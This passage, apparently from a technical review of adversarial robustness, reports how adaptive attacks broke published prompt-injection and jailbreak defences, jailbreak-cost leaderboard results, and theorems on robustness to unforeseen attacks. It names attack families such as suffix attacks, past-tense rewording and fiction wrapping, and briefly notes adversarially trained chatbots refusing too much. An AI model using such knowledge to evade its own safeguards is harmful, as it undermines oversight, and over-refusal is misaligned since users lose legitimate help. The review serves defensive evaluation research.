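| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (runs the model twice and compares its actions) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
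| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a developer could have added any of the seven defences to that model and reported an attack success rate of zero. By the rule of three, no successes in 80 scenarios puts an upper limit of about 4% on the fixed attack's success rate. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of the same scenarios, and its successful attacks typically took fewer than 60 queries.

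The other five defences did no better. Attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, but Nasr and colleagues raised that rate to 96%. Their attacks always succeeded against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, which also rely on training, and succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to the prompt. Data Sentinel's designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case they tried.

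The lower figures for GPT-5 Mini don't show that it was safe in the remaining scenarios. Nasr and colleagues expect the search to succeed in those too with a larger budget. They also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contestants and the search both attempted 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one contestant succeeded in every one, including those where the search had failed. The comparison favours the contestants because many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once.

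Nasr and colleagues compare the three training-based defences with early adversarial training for images, which used fixed or weak attacks and quickly failed against adaptive ones. They write that only optimising perturbations inside the training loop has given meaningful robustness, and only "for the space of attacks used during optimization".

The evidence they cite for this comes from image classifiers. The twelve defences they studied don't include R2D2, MixAT or the other methods from the last section that search for attacks on the current model, so the study doesn't show how well those methods would resist attack. Searching for attacks during training isn't sufficient either, as the collapse of one-step training showed. The qualification about the space of attacks is also ambiguous, since for an image classifier it could mean the whole ball or only the points that PGD reached.

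Newer systems show the same pattern. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong et al., 2026) tested agents that browse websites on a user's behalf. The attacks, which could adapt to each defence over at most ten rounds, succeeded about 92% of the time on average across 21 combinations of agent and defence.

### Claims that an experiment can check

A failed attack can't prove that a defence is robust, but developers can at least make claims that a successful attack would clearly refute. Athalye and colleagues recommend stating the accuracy, the perturbation set and the attacker's knowledge, for example 90% accuracy against any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.031 by an attacker with full access to the model. The claim "our model is robust to jailbreaks" is much harder to refute, because developers can dispute whether a given prompt was a jailbreak or whether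 the answer was harmful.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* proposes narrower tests for language models, such as whether an attack can make a model use a slur. Slurs are a small part of what people mean by harm, but a program can detect them far more reliably than it can judge instructions for a weapon. The paper also recommends open models and shared leaderboards so that other researchers can reproduce the results.

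Another of its proposals would make failed attacks more informative. Researchers would train a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a particular hidden input, then use an attack program to try to obtain the key. Since they know that a successful input exists, a failed attack would show that the program's search missed it.

An attack that can change an image without limit should always succeed, so evaluators can use one to check that their search works. Automated attacks on language models often fail even with no limit on the prompt, so evaluators can't tell whether the model is robust or the search is poor. If they planted failures in a model, by making it fail on inputs they had chosen, they could measure how often the search finds those inputs. If it found 18 of 20, then finding no failures in an ordinary model would be stronger evidence of robustness than if it had found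 two. But this inference holds only if natural failures are about as easy to find as planted ones, and nobody knows whether they are.

The paper raises the objection that simple tests may miss real weaknesses, such as vulnerability to polite and past-tense rewordings, which people discovered and automated attacks did not. A defence might pass every test for slurs and hidden keys but still fail against these rewordings.

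It also predicted, in February 2025, that outsiders, who had broken image defences in large numbers, would be unlikely to do the same to language-model defences because the work would cost too much. *The Attacker Moves Second* appeared eight months later. Many of its authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so the prediction may still hold for researchers with smaller budgets.

### Is a price a substitute for a class?

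Evaluators can also measure how much effort a successful attack takes, though this does not show which attacks a model resists. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The UK AI Security Institute, where Davies works, had nevertheless broken every system it tested.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, published a leaderboard in July 2026 that measures the effort in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) defines a universal jailbreak as a technique that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The researchers assembled 67 building blocks, drawn from public and in-house sources, that combine into more than 100 million possible jailbreaks. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that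 an experienced tester put together.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The last two prices come from the rule of three. With no successes in 1,000 random combinations, Timm and colleagues can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 would work. At that rate, an attacker trying combinations at random would need about 334 attempts on average to find one that works, which the researchers estimate would cost $14,200.

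They describe this as the least an attacker would have to spend, but it is a limit on the average cost. If 3 in 1,000 combinations worked, an attacker who tested only 100 would have a 26% chance of finding one, for about 30% of the price. The figure also assumes that the attacker chooses at random, and the expert's judgement greatly raised the success rate using the same building blocks. For Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations worked, compared with 77% of the expert's, a 12-fold increase. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%, a 26-fold increase.

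The tests excluded attacks that adjust to a model's responses, the kind that broke the twelve defences. Timm and colleagues left these attacks for a later version because of the resources they require, but acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

The automated judge could also undercount successes. In a comparison with human labels, it missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. At those rates, a technique that really worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% on average and fall below the 75% threshold.

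The leaderboard can't show how much adversarial training contributes to a price, because it tests whole commercial systems, which may include filters on prompts and answers as well as monitors that check the model's reasoning. Timm and colleagues attribute the best results to more than a year of work on such layered defences.

Estimating the price of breaking a defence has practical advantages over specifying a class of attacks it resists. Nobody has to define the set of harmful prompts, results for different models are easy to compare, and the estimate is relevant to attackers with limited money. A price also avoids an all-or-nothing verdict, which matters if every system can eventually be broken.

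Some researchers who have broken defences object to this way of measuring robustness. Athalye and colleagues argue that if two defences are otherwise equally robust, one that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues accept that computational difficulty can provide real security, as it does in cryptography, but they don't consider a defence secure if a few days of computing can break it. They ask whether a defence works at all against a determined attacker, while the leaderboard is more relevant when the attacker might give up or switch to a weaker model.

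Prices have the same asymmetry as other claims of robustness. The $58 figure for Grok 4.5 shows that an attacker with FAR.AI's tools can break the tested version cheaply, and no later discovery can change that. The $14,200 figure doesn't rule out cheaper attacks, because the class of attacks that cost less than $14,200 is defined by the attacker's budget and includes methods that nobody has tried. The experiment supports a limit on random draws from one toolkit, which is precise but covers few real attackers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the result as "not a certificate of safety" and the prices as specific to an attacker with FAR.AI's tools.

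The measured cost of a jailbreak can also change without any change to the model, because it is the number of queries multiplied by what the developer charges for each one. Halving the charge halves the cost. This is the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which people can then share. Once someone publishes one that works, the next attacker pays only for the queries.

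## Can a theorem carry robustness from the trained class to a wider one?

Experiments with held-out attacks cover only the attacks that somebody tries. A theorem could cover the rest by bounding how much a model's robust risk can rise when the attacker moves from the class of attacks used in training to a wider one. Researchers have proved results of this kind for image classifiers and for suffixes added to prompts.

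*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) considers a developer who trains against perturbation sets S(x) and an attacker who uses larger sets T(x) that contain them. If T(x) were inside S(x) instead, the developer would need no new theorem, because the worst point in a set is at least as bad as the worst point in any of its subsets.

### Splitting the gap

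Let $L_S(f)$ and $L_T(f)$ be the robust risks of a network f under the trained class S and the wider class T, and let $\hat L_S(f)$ be its average worst-case loss under S on the training images. The developer wants to know $L_T(f)$ but can at best measure $\hat L_S(f)$. The difference between them, $L_T(f)-\hat L_S(f)$, is the sum of a threat-model gap, $L_T(f)-L_S(f)$, and a sample gap, $L_S(f)-\hat L_S(f)$.

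The sample gap is the generalisation gap discussed earlier, which comes from moving to new images while the class of attacks stays the same. Earlier theorems had bounded the sample gap for various learning methods, but Dai and colleagues knew of no bound on the threat-model gap. This split uses the true worst loss on each training image, so it leaves out the search gap.

### Bounding the threat-model gap

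Dai and colleagues treat the network as a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, followed by a classifier g, which turns those numbers into scores. They define the variation of h as the largest distance between the features of any two points in the perturbation set, averaged over images:

$$V(h,T)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{u,v\,\in\,T(x)}\lVert h(u)-h(v)\rVert_2\Big]$$

If σ is a Lipschitz constant for g and ρ is one for the loss, then

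$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

The proof is short:

1. For one image, take the worst point in T(x) and the worst point in S(x). The threat-model gap is the average difference between their losses.
2. The losses differ by at most ρ times the distance between the network's scores at the two points.
3. The scores differ by at most σ times the distance between the features.
4. Both points lie in T(x), because T(x) contains S(x). The distance between their features is therefore at most the largest distance between any two points of T(x). Averaging over images gives the bound.

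Suppose the input is a single number, x = 0.3, and the network's score is 3x. The loss is max(0, 1 − score), so it is at least 1 whenever the score has the wrong sign. Training covers changes to x of up to 0.1, and the attacker can change x by up to 0.2. The lowest score is 0.6 in the trained class and 0.3 in the wider one, so the worst loss rises from 0.4 to 0.7. The only feature is the score, which ranges from 0.3 to 1.5 over the wider class, a variation of 1.2. With both Lipschitz constants equal to 1, the theorem bounds the loss only by 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6, which doesn't rule out a misclassification.

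The bound is loose partly because its proof uses only one fact about S(x), that T(x) contains it. The bound would therefore allow for a gap even if the two classes were identical. Dai and colleagues also prove a tighter version, which uses the largest distance in features from any point of T(x) to its nearest point in S(x). In the example, the point of T(x) furthest from S(x) is 0.1, and the nearest trained point is 0.2. Their scores differ by 0.3, so the bound on the loss is 0.7, which is exact and rules out an error.

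### Expansion functions

Both versions require someone to know how the features behave across T(x), which a developer who trains only on S(x) doesn't know. Dai and colleagues therefore look for an expansion function s, which converts variation on the trained class into a limit on variation on the wider one:

$$V(h,T)\;\le\;s\big(V(h,S)\big)\quad\text{for every } h \text{ that the training could choose}$$

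The function must never decrease as its input grows, must never be smaller than its input, and must approach zero as its input does. If such a function exists, a developer can reduce the upper bound on the threat-model gap by making the features vary less on S(x), without knowing anything else about T(x).

Such a theorem cannot help when a network is trained on clean images alone. Each S(x) then contains only the original image, so the variation on S is zero for every network, robust or not. An expansion function must map zero to zero, so it would imply that no attack in the wider class changes the features at all. That holds only if every feature extractor the training can choose is constant, and constant extractors are useless for classification.

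For linear features and ℓp balls, an expansion function does exist, and it is a straight line. Suppose h multiplies the image by a matrix W whose largest singular value is at most B times its smallest. Two points of an ℓ2 ball of radius ε can be up to 2ε apart. The variation on that ball is therefore at least 2ε times the smallest singular value and at most 2ε times the largest. If the trained ball has radius ε₁ and the wider one ε₂, it follows that

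$$V(h,T)\;\le\;B\,\frac{\varepsilon_2}{\varepsilon_1}\,V(h,S)$$

With B = 10 and a radius that doubles, the formula allows the variation to grow 20-fold. Similar formulas cover other norms, and those for ℓ∞ balls are also multiplied by the square root of the number of pixel values. On CIFAR10 that square root is about 55, so with the same B, doubling the radius allows the variation to grow more than 1,100-fold.

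A simpler argument gives a much better result and doesn't need B. In a linear extractor, doubling a perturbation doubles its effect on the features, so doubling the radius doubles the variation. If the wider class uses a different norm, one can enlarge the trained ball until it contains that class, and the variation grows by at most the same factor as the ball. On CIFAR10, an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 has to grow by a factor of about 3.5 to contain the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, so a slope of 3.5 works for every linear extractor.

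This argument fails for deep networks, which can be flat inside the trained class and steep just outside it. The one-number margin used earlier to illustrate the search gap is an example:

$$m(x)=1-10\,\max(0,\;x-0.8)$$

One network with a single ReLU unit has zero variation on the trained class when the only input is x = 0 and training covers changes of up to 0.5. On a wider class of changes up to 1, its margin falls from 1 to −1, a variation of 2. Therefore, no expansion function exists for any family of networks that includes this one.

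Robustness may carry over more predictably in networks produced by ordinary training. Dai and colleagues measured 315 saved versions of 15 ResNet-18 classifiers for each trained class. For every pair of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 classes they tried, a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above all the plotted points. A straight line also bounded the points for attacks that bend the image. But these plots describe only the networks they measured, and a guarantee would require showing why training can't produce a network above the line.

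### Penalising variation

The theory suggests adding a penalty on variation to adversarial training:

$$\min_f\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}L(f(x'),y_i)\;+\;\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert_2\Big]$$

A PGD search moves two points at once to increase the distance between their features. In the main experiments, Dai and colleagues used the network's final scores as the features, so σ equals 1.

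They trained CIFAR10 networks against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 or ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5. In the next table, an image counts as correct only if the network also resists the trained class, so every test class contains the trained one. The last column covers all the attacks together, including a recolouring attack that alone lowered accuracy by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

| ResNet-18 training | Clean | Trained class | ℓ∞, 12/255 | ℓ2, size 1 | Spatial | All attacks |
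|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 82.83% | 47.47% | 28.09% | 24.94% | 4.38% | 2.48% |
| ℓ∞ with penalty | 72.91% | 48.84% | 33.69% | 24.38% | 18.62% | 12.59% |
| ℓ2 | 88.49% | 66.65% | 6.44% | 34.72% | 0.76% | 0.33% |
| ℓ2 with penalty | 85.21% | 67.38% | 13.43% | 40.74% | 34.40% | 11.77% |

Testing only the trained class would have shown almost no difference between the networks with and without the penalty. The penalty raised the ℓ∞ network's accuracy against all the attacks together (union accuracy) from 2.48% to 12.59%. Most of that gain came from better resistance to spatial attacks, and accuracy against larger ℓ2 changes didn't improve. Clean accuracy fell by about ten points. The improvement in union accuracy wasn't luck, since the average over three training runs was 2.16% without the penalty and 13.35% with it.

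Attackers could still break about seven in eight images. Developers who know the attacks in advance can do much better. In a separate comparison, a ResNet-18 trained on all the attacks had a union accuracy of 27.23% and a clean accuracy of 77.81%, while the penalised ℓ∞ network had a union accuracy of 10.58%. The result reversed for a larger network, which had a union accuracy of 4.98% when trained on every attack and 13.26% with the penalty. Dai and colleagues think shorter training may explain this.

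The penalty worked better with perceptual adversarial training. When training limited the perceptual distance to 1, the penalty raised CIFAR10 accuracy under the Lagrangian attack from 9.8% to 30.8%, so some of the failures within the perceptual class were avoidable. Clean accuracy also rose slightly, from 71.6% to 72.5%.

### How loose is the bound?

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds "can be quite loose and may not be good predictors of unforeseen loss". To check, they used the slopes from their plots to predict the loss on wider classes. For the unpenalised ℓ∞ network, the predicted loss at 16/255 was 12.85 and the measured loss was 2.44. With the penalty, the predicted loss was 3.64 and the measured loss was 1.76. The prediction improved because the penalised network varied less, so the slope multiplied a smaller number.

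All twelve of the paper's predictions are for cross-entropy loss, and all exceed 1. A network can misclassify every image with an average loss only slightly above 0.69, so none of the predictions guarantees any accuracy.

Two of the predictions were also too low, since a valid upper bound can't be below the true value. For ℓ2 networks attacked at twice the trained radius, the predicted losses were 1.91 and 1.16, but the measured losses were 1.93 and 1.51. One possible reason is that the figure for the variation came from a gradient search, which can only underestimate it. The search gap therefore affects the calculated bound as well as the training.

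A later theorem by some of the same researchers, in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, does not require one class to contain the other. It uses the farthest that each of two attacks can move the network's scores from the scores on the clean image. The gap between the robust risks under the two attacks is at most the loss's Lipschitz constant times the average sum of these two distances, plus an allowance for sampling error. With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 1.4% of the largest possible loss.

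The theorem requires a loss that is both bounded and Lipschitz. Neither of the usual choices fits well, because an error count jumps at the decision boundary and cross-entropy has no fixed maximum. A capped loss would satisfy both conditions. Whatever the loss, getting a number from the theorem requires specifying the second attack and finding out how far it can move the scores. The theorem can therefore explain a gap between two known classes, but it can't give a value for an attack that nobody has described.

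### Short suffixes against long ones

For language models, one way to widen an attack class is to let the attacker add a longer suffix to the prompt. Longer suffixes make stronger attacks but take more computation to find. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that training on suffixes of length proportional to √M is enough to protect a model against suffixes of length M.

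They prove a version of this for the regression model that Fu and Wang later adapted, a single-layer transformer with linear attention that learns from worked examples in its prompt. The prompt contains N clean examples, followed by M more that represent the suffix. Each example is a random vector with d coordinates, and the attacker can move each of the last M by up to ε in ℓ2 distance.

The robust risk after training is at most

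$$O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

The square-root rule comes from the last term. In this model, adversarial training has the same effect as a penalty on large weights, and the penalty grows with the square of the training length. When the penalty dominates, the weights shrink in proportion to 1/M_train² and their squares in proportion to 1/M_train⁴. The squared error that an attacker can cause grows with M_test². If the attacker's suffix quadruples from 100 to 400, doubling the training length from 20 to 40 keeps the last term the same.

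To simplify the problem, the theorem assumes that training minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss instead of the loss itself, and that it runs for an infinite time in infinitely small steps from a particular starting point. It also requires that the altered examples don't greatly outnumber the clean ones and that ε grows in proportion to √d. The attacker has the same ε in training and testing, so the two attacks differ only in length.

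The bound describes how the risk may grow with suffix length, but it doesn't show that training produces a good predictor. In its exact form, it is at least twice the average squared answer. A model that always answers zero is unaffected by any attack, and its robust risk is half the average squared answer. The bound is therefore at least four times the risk of this useless model. Shrinking the weights also moves the trained model towards always answering zero, much as some adversarially trained chatbots learn to refuse too much.

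### Tests on five language models

Fu and colleagues trained five language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens. They then attacked the models with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens, using GCG and four other suffix attacks on 100 harmful requests. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of attacks of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. A reduction of that size could still leave a 90% success rate at around 60%, but many of the reductions were far larger. Two of the attacks almost never succeeded after training.

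Shorter training was also cheaper. For Vicuna-7B it took 13.8 hours at length 20 and 20.4 hours at length 50.

To test the theory, Fu and colleagues compared attack success rates with the ratio √M_test/M_train. For GCG, the attack used in training, the correlation was above 0.7 on all five models. It was less consistent for the other attacks. On Llama-3-8B, for example, it was 0.26 for BEAST and zero for GCQ, and neither correlation was statistically significant. Fu and colleagues suggest that training on one attack may not generalise well to others.

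The correlations provide little support for the square root in particular. Over the 48 combinations of training and test length, √M_test/M_train has a correlation of 0.96 with M_test/M_train, so success rates that followed either ratio would also correlate strongly with the other. The experiments show that training on short suffixes helps against longer ones, but they don't show how quickly the required training length grows with test length.

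Results on other kinds of attack were mixed. Before training, DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of fiction, succeeded on 76% of requests to Vicuna-7B. Training at length 20 or more reduced this to zero. PAIR, the rewriting attack, succeeded on 84% before training and afterwards on 53% at length 5, 42% at length 20 and 55% at length 50. Suffix training gave some protection against rewriting, but making the suffixes longer didn't reliably add to it.

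### Extensions that someone can measure

Both groups need to measure how far the wider class extends beyond the trained one. Fu and colleagues measure this by attack length and keep everything else about the attack the same. Dai and colleagues put fewer limits on the shape of the wider class, but they still need to know how much the features vary across it or have an expansion function that limits this variation.

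A request in the past tense satisfies neither requirement, because it isn't a longer version of a suffix and nobody can calculate the largest change in a model's features over all the ways of rewording a request. The bound for distributional adversarial training has a similar problem, because nobody knows how far its diffusion model is from the true distribution of prompts. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) instead lets the learner consult an attack oracle for the class, and gives guarantees against any attack algorithm for that class if the oracle is perfect.

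### How likely are the remaining jailbreaks?

A different kind of theorem would put an upper limit on how often a trained model still fails. *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, asks whether anyone can give "a PAC-Bayes or compressive bound on remaining jailbreak probability". It lists this among new questions on which the institute knew of no earlier work.

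Both kinds of bound are standard tools for showing that a model will do about as well on new data as in training. A PAC-Bayes bound is tighter when training has moved the model less from a starting guess that doesn't depend on the data. A compression bound is tighter when the model has a shorter description. If k bits describe the model and n independent prompts test it, then with confidence 1 − γ its true failure rate exceeds the measured rate by at most

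$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2+\ln(1/\gamma)}{2n}}$$

Suppose a one-megabyte file describes how adversarial training changed a published model. The file contains 8 million bits, so limiting the excess to ten percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 277 million training prompts. The training sets described earlier contained at most a few thousand. A useful bound would need a much shorter description or some other way to exploit the structure of the problem, and it would still cover only prompts from the same distribution as the training set.

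One question on the same list is whether a model that checks its own output has a provably larger set of safe inputs than one with adversarial training alone. Another is how much extra data, or how large a parameter change, would be needed to provably rule out an adversarial string that someone finds after deployment. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025, and the first 60 grants include work on learning theory.

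No one has published the bound that the institute asked for, but some papers give partial answers to narrower questions. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The model samples each token at random, so the same prompt can produce both safe and harmful answers. If 10,000 sampled answers are all harmless, we can be 99% confident that the probability of a harmful answer is at most about 0.05%.

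The paper's main contribution is a lower bound on the probability that a prompt produces a harmful answer, and this bound doesn't depend on statistical confidence. An algorithm searches the tree of possible answers, using the model's internal features to favour branches that are likely to turn harmful. Once an answer has become harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too. If the search finds two separate harmful openings with probabilities of 0.0004 and 0.0001, the total probability of harm is at least 0.0005, even if the search missed others. This can prove that a prompt is dangerous, but a safety guarantee needs an upper bound. Results for one prompt also don't limit the failure rate on another.

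*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts randomised smoothing to cover variants of a prompt. The method makes many copies of the prompt, keeping the structural part and randomly removing tokens from the rest, then combines the model's responses to them. They also train the model to cope with the missing text. On Llama-3, this reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%.

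The certificate covers a limited number of changed tokens, and the limit depends on how many copies contain none of them. If each copy keeps 20 of 100 tokens and an attacker changes three, about 51% of the copies are unaffected. With a simple majority vote, the original result is certain to survive only if more than 99% of the copies supported it. If the attacker changes four tokens, only 40% of the copies are unaffected, so the vote can't guarantee anything. The certificate therefore doesn't cover most paraphrases, which change more than four tokens.

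SmoothLLM, another defence, makes random changes to a prompt's characters and combines the responses. Its original guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that success rates for GCG and PAIR decline gradually instead. It uses a weaker assumption, that the attack fails with at least a stated probability.

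The guarantee depends heavily on the probability that an attack still works on an altered copy of the prompt. Suppose the defence makes ten altered copies and fails if at least six of them produce a harmful answer. If the attack works on an altered copy 10% of the time, the defence fails about 0.015% of the time, but if an attacker finds a wording that works 80% of the time, the defence fails about 97% of the time.

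## Can a learner become robust to a class it is never told?

A learner can become robust to a class of attacks it is never told about if an attack program finds every failure for it and the classifiers it chooses from are simple in a particular sense. Montasser and colleagues proved this in their 2021 work on unknown perturbation sets. Adversarial training also learns only from the failures an attack program returns, so their theorems show what would have to be true for such a method to have a guarantee.

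### Two measures of a family of classifiers

A learner chooses its classifier from a family, such as all networks with a given architecture. Learning theorists call this family a hypothesis class and measure its complexity in several ways.

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a family of classifiers is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, a family is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Learnable means that some number of examples, the same for every data distribution, is enough for a learner to do almost as well as the best classifier in the family, with high probability.

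In online learning, the learner predicts the label of one input at a time and sees the right answer after each prediction. The Littlestone dimension of a family of classifiers is the number of mistakes an adversary can force the best online learner to make, as long as some classifier in the family fits all the answers.

The two can be very different. Take 1,024 positions in a row and 1,024 classifiers called thresholds, where threshold i labels positions 1 to i positive and the rest negative. Some thresholds label position 600 positive and others label it negative, but none labels position 500 negative and position 600 positive. No pair of positions gets all four possible labellings, so the family's VC dimension is 1.

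This family of 1,024 classifiers has Littlestone dimension 10. Each time, the adversary asks about a position that half of the remaining classifiers label positive, then declares the learner's prediction wrong. Halving 1,024 ten times leaves one classifier, so the adversary can force ten mistakes. A learner that always sides with the majority of the remaining classifiers rules out at least half of them with each mistake, so it never makes more than ten. By the same argument, the Littlestone dimension of any finite family is at most the base-2 logarithm of its size. If the cut-off can be any real number, the VC dimension is still 1 but the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

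### When the learner knows the perturbation set

*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) studies learners that are given the perturbation set U(x). It proves that they can robustly learn every family of classifiers with finite VC dimension, whatever the perturbation set. For some families, though, the learner has to output a classifier from outside the family.

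In rough outline, the counterexample starts with 300 photographs, all labelled "positive", each surrounded by a ball that doesn't overlap the others. Each classifier in the family labels everything positive except 100 points, one in each of the balls around 100 of the photographs. There is one classifier for every choice of 100 photographs, and no two classifiers get the same point wrong, which keeps the VC dimension at 1. The data distribution contains only 200 of the photographs. One classifier has all its errors in the balls around the other 100, so its robust risk is zero.

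A learner that has seen 100 of the photographs can avoid every classifier with a fault near any of them. But it can't tell which of the other 200 photographs belong to the distribution. Whichever classifier it picks, on average 50 of its 100 faults will be near photographs that belong, which makes the robust risk 25%. Larger versions of the construction work against larger samples, and Montasser and colleagues combined them into a single family for which no number of examples is enough.

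A majority vote solves the problem. At most one classifier is wrong at any point, so a vote among any three of them is right everywhere. This vote isn't in the family, because every member has 100 faults. A learner that may output such a vote is called improper, while a proper learner must choose from the family.

Adversarial training picks weights for a fixed architecture, so it is a proper learner. The counterexample shows that such a learner can fail on new images even if its search is perfect, its training loss is zero and a fully robust network exists in the family. In 2019, Montasser and colleagues left open whether this happens with real network architectures. The limitation also depends on how the family is defined, since one large network can compute the vote of several small ones.

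Allowing the learner some slack doesn't remove the limitation. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) studies learners that must resist one perturbation set but only have to compete with the best classifier for a larger one, such as a ball with a slightly larger radius. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) report in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that proper learning is still impossible for some families of classifiers with VC dimension 1.

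A finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. Suppose the set of inputs is infinite and the family contains every possible classifier, so its VC dimension is infinite. If the attacker can turn any input into any other, only the two classifiers that give every input the same label are worth considering, and a single example is enough to choose between them. *Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) gives a dimension that describes exactly which families are robustly learnable. It depends on the perturbation set as well as the family.

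### How many examples and how many models?

The number of examples in the 2019 theorem could grow exponentially with the VC dimension. Two papers from 2026 independently reduced this to linear growth, which is the best possible. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri both use bagging, an old technique that trains many classifiers on random parts of the data and takes a majority vote. Each classifier has to make as few robust errors as possible on its own part. For a family of VC dimension d with a perfectly robust member, the vote has a robust risk of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of examples proportional to

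$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

In the worst case, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri also obtained the best possible rate when no member of the family is perfectly robust.

In their version, each training example has a 50% chance of going into each part of the data. Suppose an attack z near an example x fools the vote of all the classifiers trained without x. At least half of those classifiers must be wrong at z. But every classifier trained with x is right at z, because training made it right throughout U(x). An error at z therefore shows that a classifier was trained without x. A family with a small VC dimension can produce only a limited number of error patterns on a fixed set of points, too few to show this for many examples, so few examples can have such an attack. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that at most 60d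 do. With d = 10 and 60,000 training examples, that is 600, or 1%.

These results are consistent with the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning. That theorem concerns particular distributions on which ordinary learning is unusually easy, while the new bounds concern the hardest distribution for each family. The linear classifiers with 10,000 coordinates described earlier have a VC dimension of 10,000, so their worst-case bound is far above both the single example that was enough for ordinary accuracy and the ten that gave good robustness.

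The vote can also require a great many training runs. Montasser proved that there are families of VC dimension d for which fewer than

$$2^{d+1}-1$$

runs are not enough. A learner that makes fewer has at least a one-in-three chance of ending with a robust risk above 20%, even with unlimited data. For d = 10, that means 2,047 runs. Many natural families need far fewer, and for linear classifiers the number grows only in proportion to d.

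All these theorems assume that each run finds the exact optimum, which adversarial training only approximates. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether a vote among adversarially trained networks would reduce robust overfitting in practice. Their theorem doesn't answer this, because it doesn't cover networks trained only to an approximate optimum.

### Learning from a perfect attack oracle

In the 2021 work, the learner no longer knows the perturbation set but can query a perfect attack oracle. The learner submits a classifier and a labelled example, and the oracle either confirms that no allowed perturbation of the example fools the classifier or returns one that does.

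Montasser and colleagues call their simplest algorithm CycleRobust. It uses an online learner that changes its classifier only after a mistake.

1. Start with the online learner's initial classifier.
2. Go through the training examples in order and ask the oracle about the current classifier on each one.
3. If the oracle returns a perturbation z of an example with label y, give z to the online learner with the label y. The learner updates the classifier.
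4. Repeat the whole pass until the classifier gets through one without a failure.

The algorithm is guaranteed to stop if some classifier in the family is robust on all the training data. That classifier labels every z correctly, so the online learner's mistakes are all on examples whose labels fit the family, and their number can't exceed the Littlestone dimension. With a dimension of 10 and 1,000 training examples, the algorithm makes at most ten corrections and eleven passes, which take at most 11,000 oracle calls.

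The final classifier is robust on every training example, but the learner also needs it to be robust on new ones. Here the proof uses the fact that the result depends only on the examples that caused a correction. Leaving out any of the others would have produced the same classifier. The classifier therefore passed the oracle's check on hundreds of examples that had no influence on it, much as if they were a test set. If k is the Littlestone dimension and m the number of training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the robust risk is at most

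$$\frac{2}{m-2k}\Big(k\ln 4+\ln\frac1\delta\Big)$$

For k = 10, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 3.4%. It covers every perturbation in U(x), including ones the oracle never returned, although the learner never received a description of the set.

Somebody still has to describe the perturbation set to build the oracle, but the learning algorithm stays the same when the set changes. To cover several sets, a developer can build an oracle for each and consult them in turn. The guarantee still requires a classifier that resists all of them, and Tramèr and Boneh's example with two incompatible attacks shows that no such classifier may exist.

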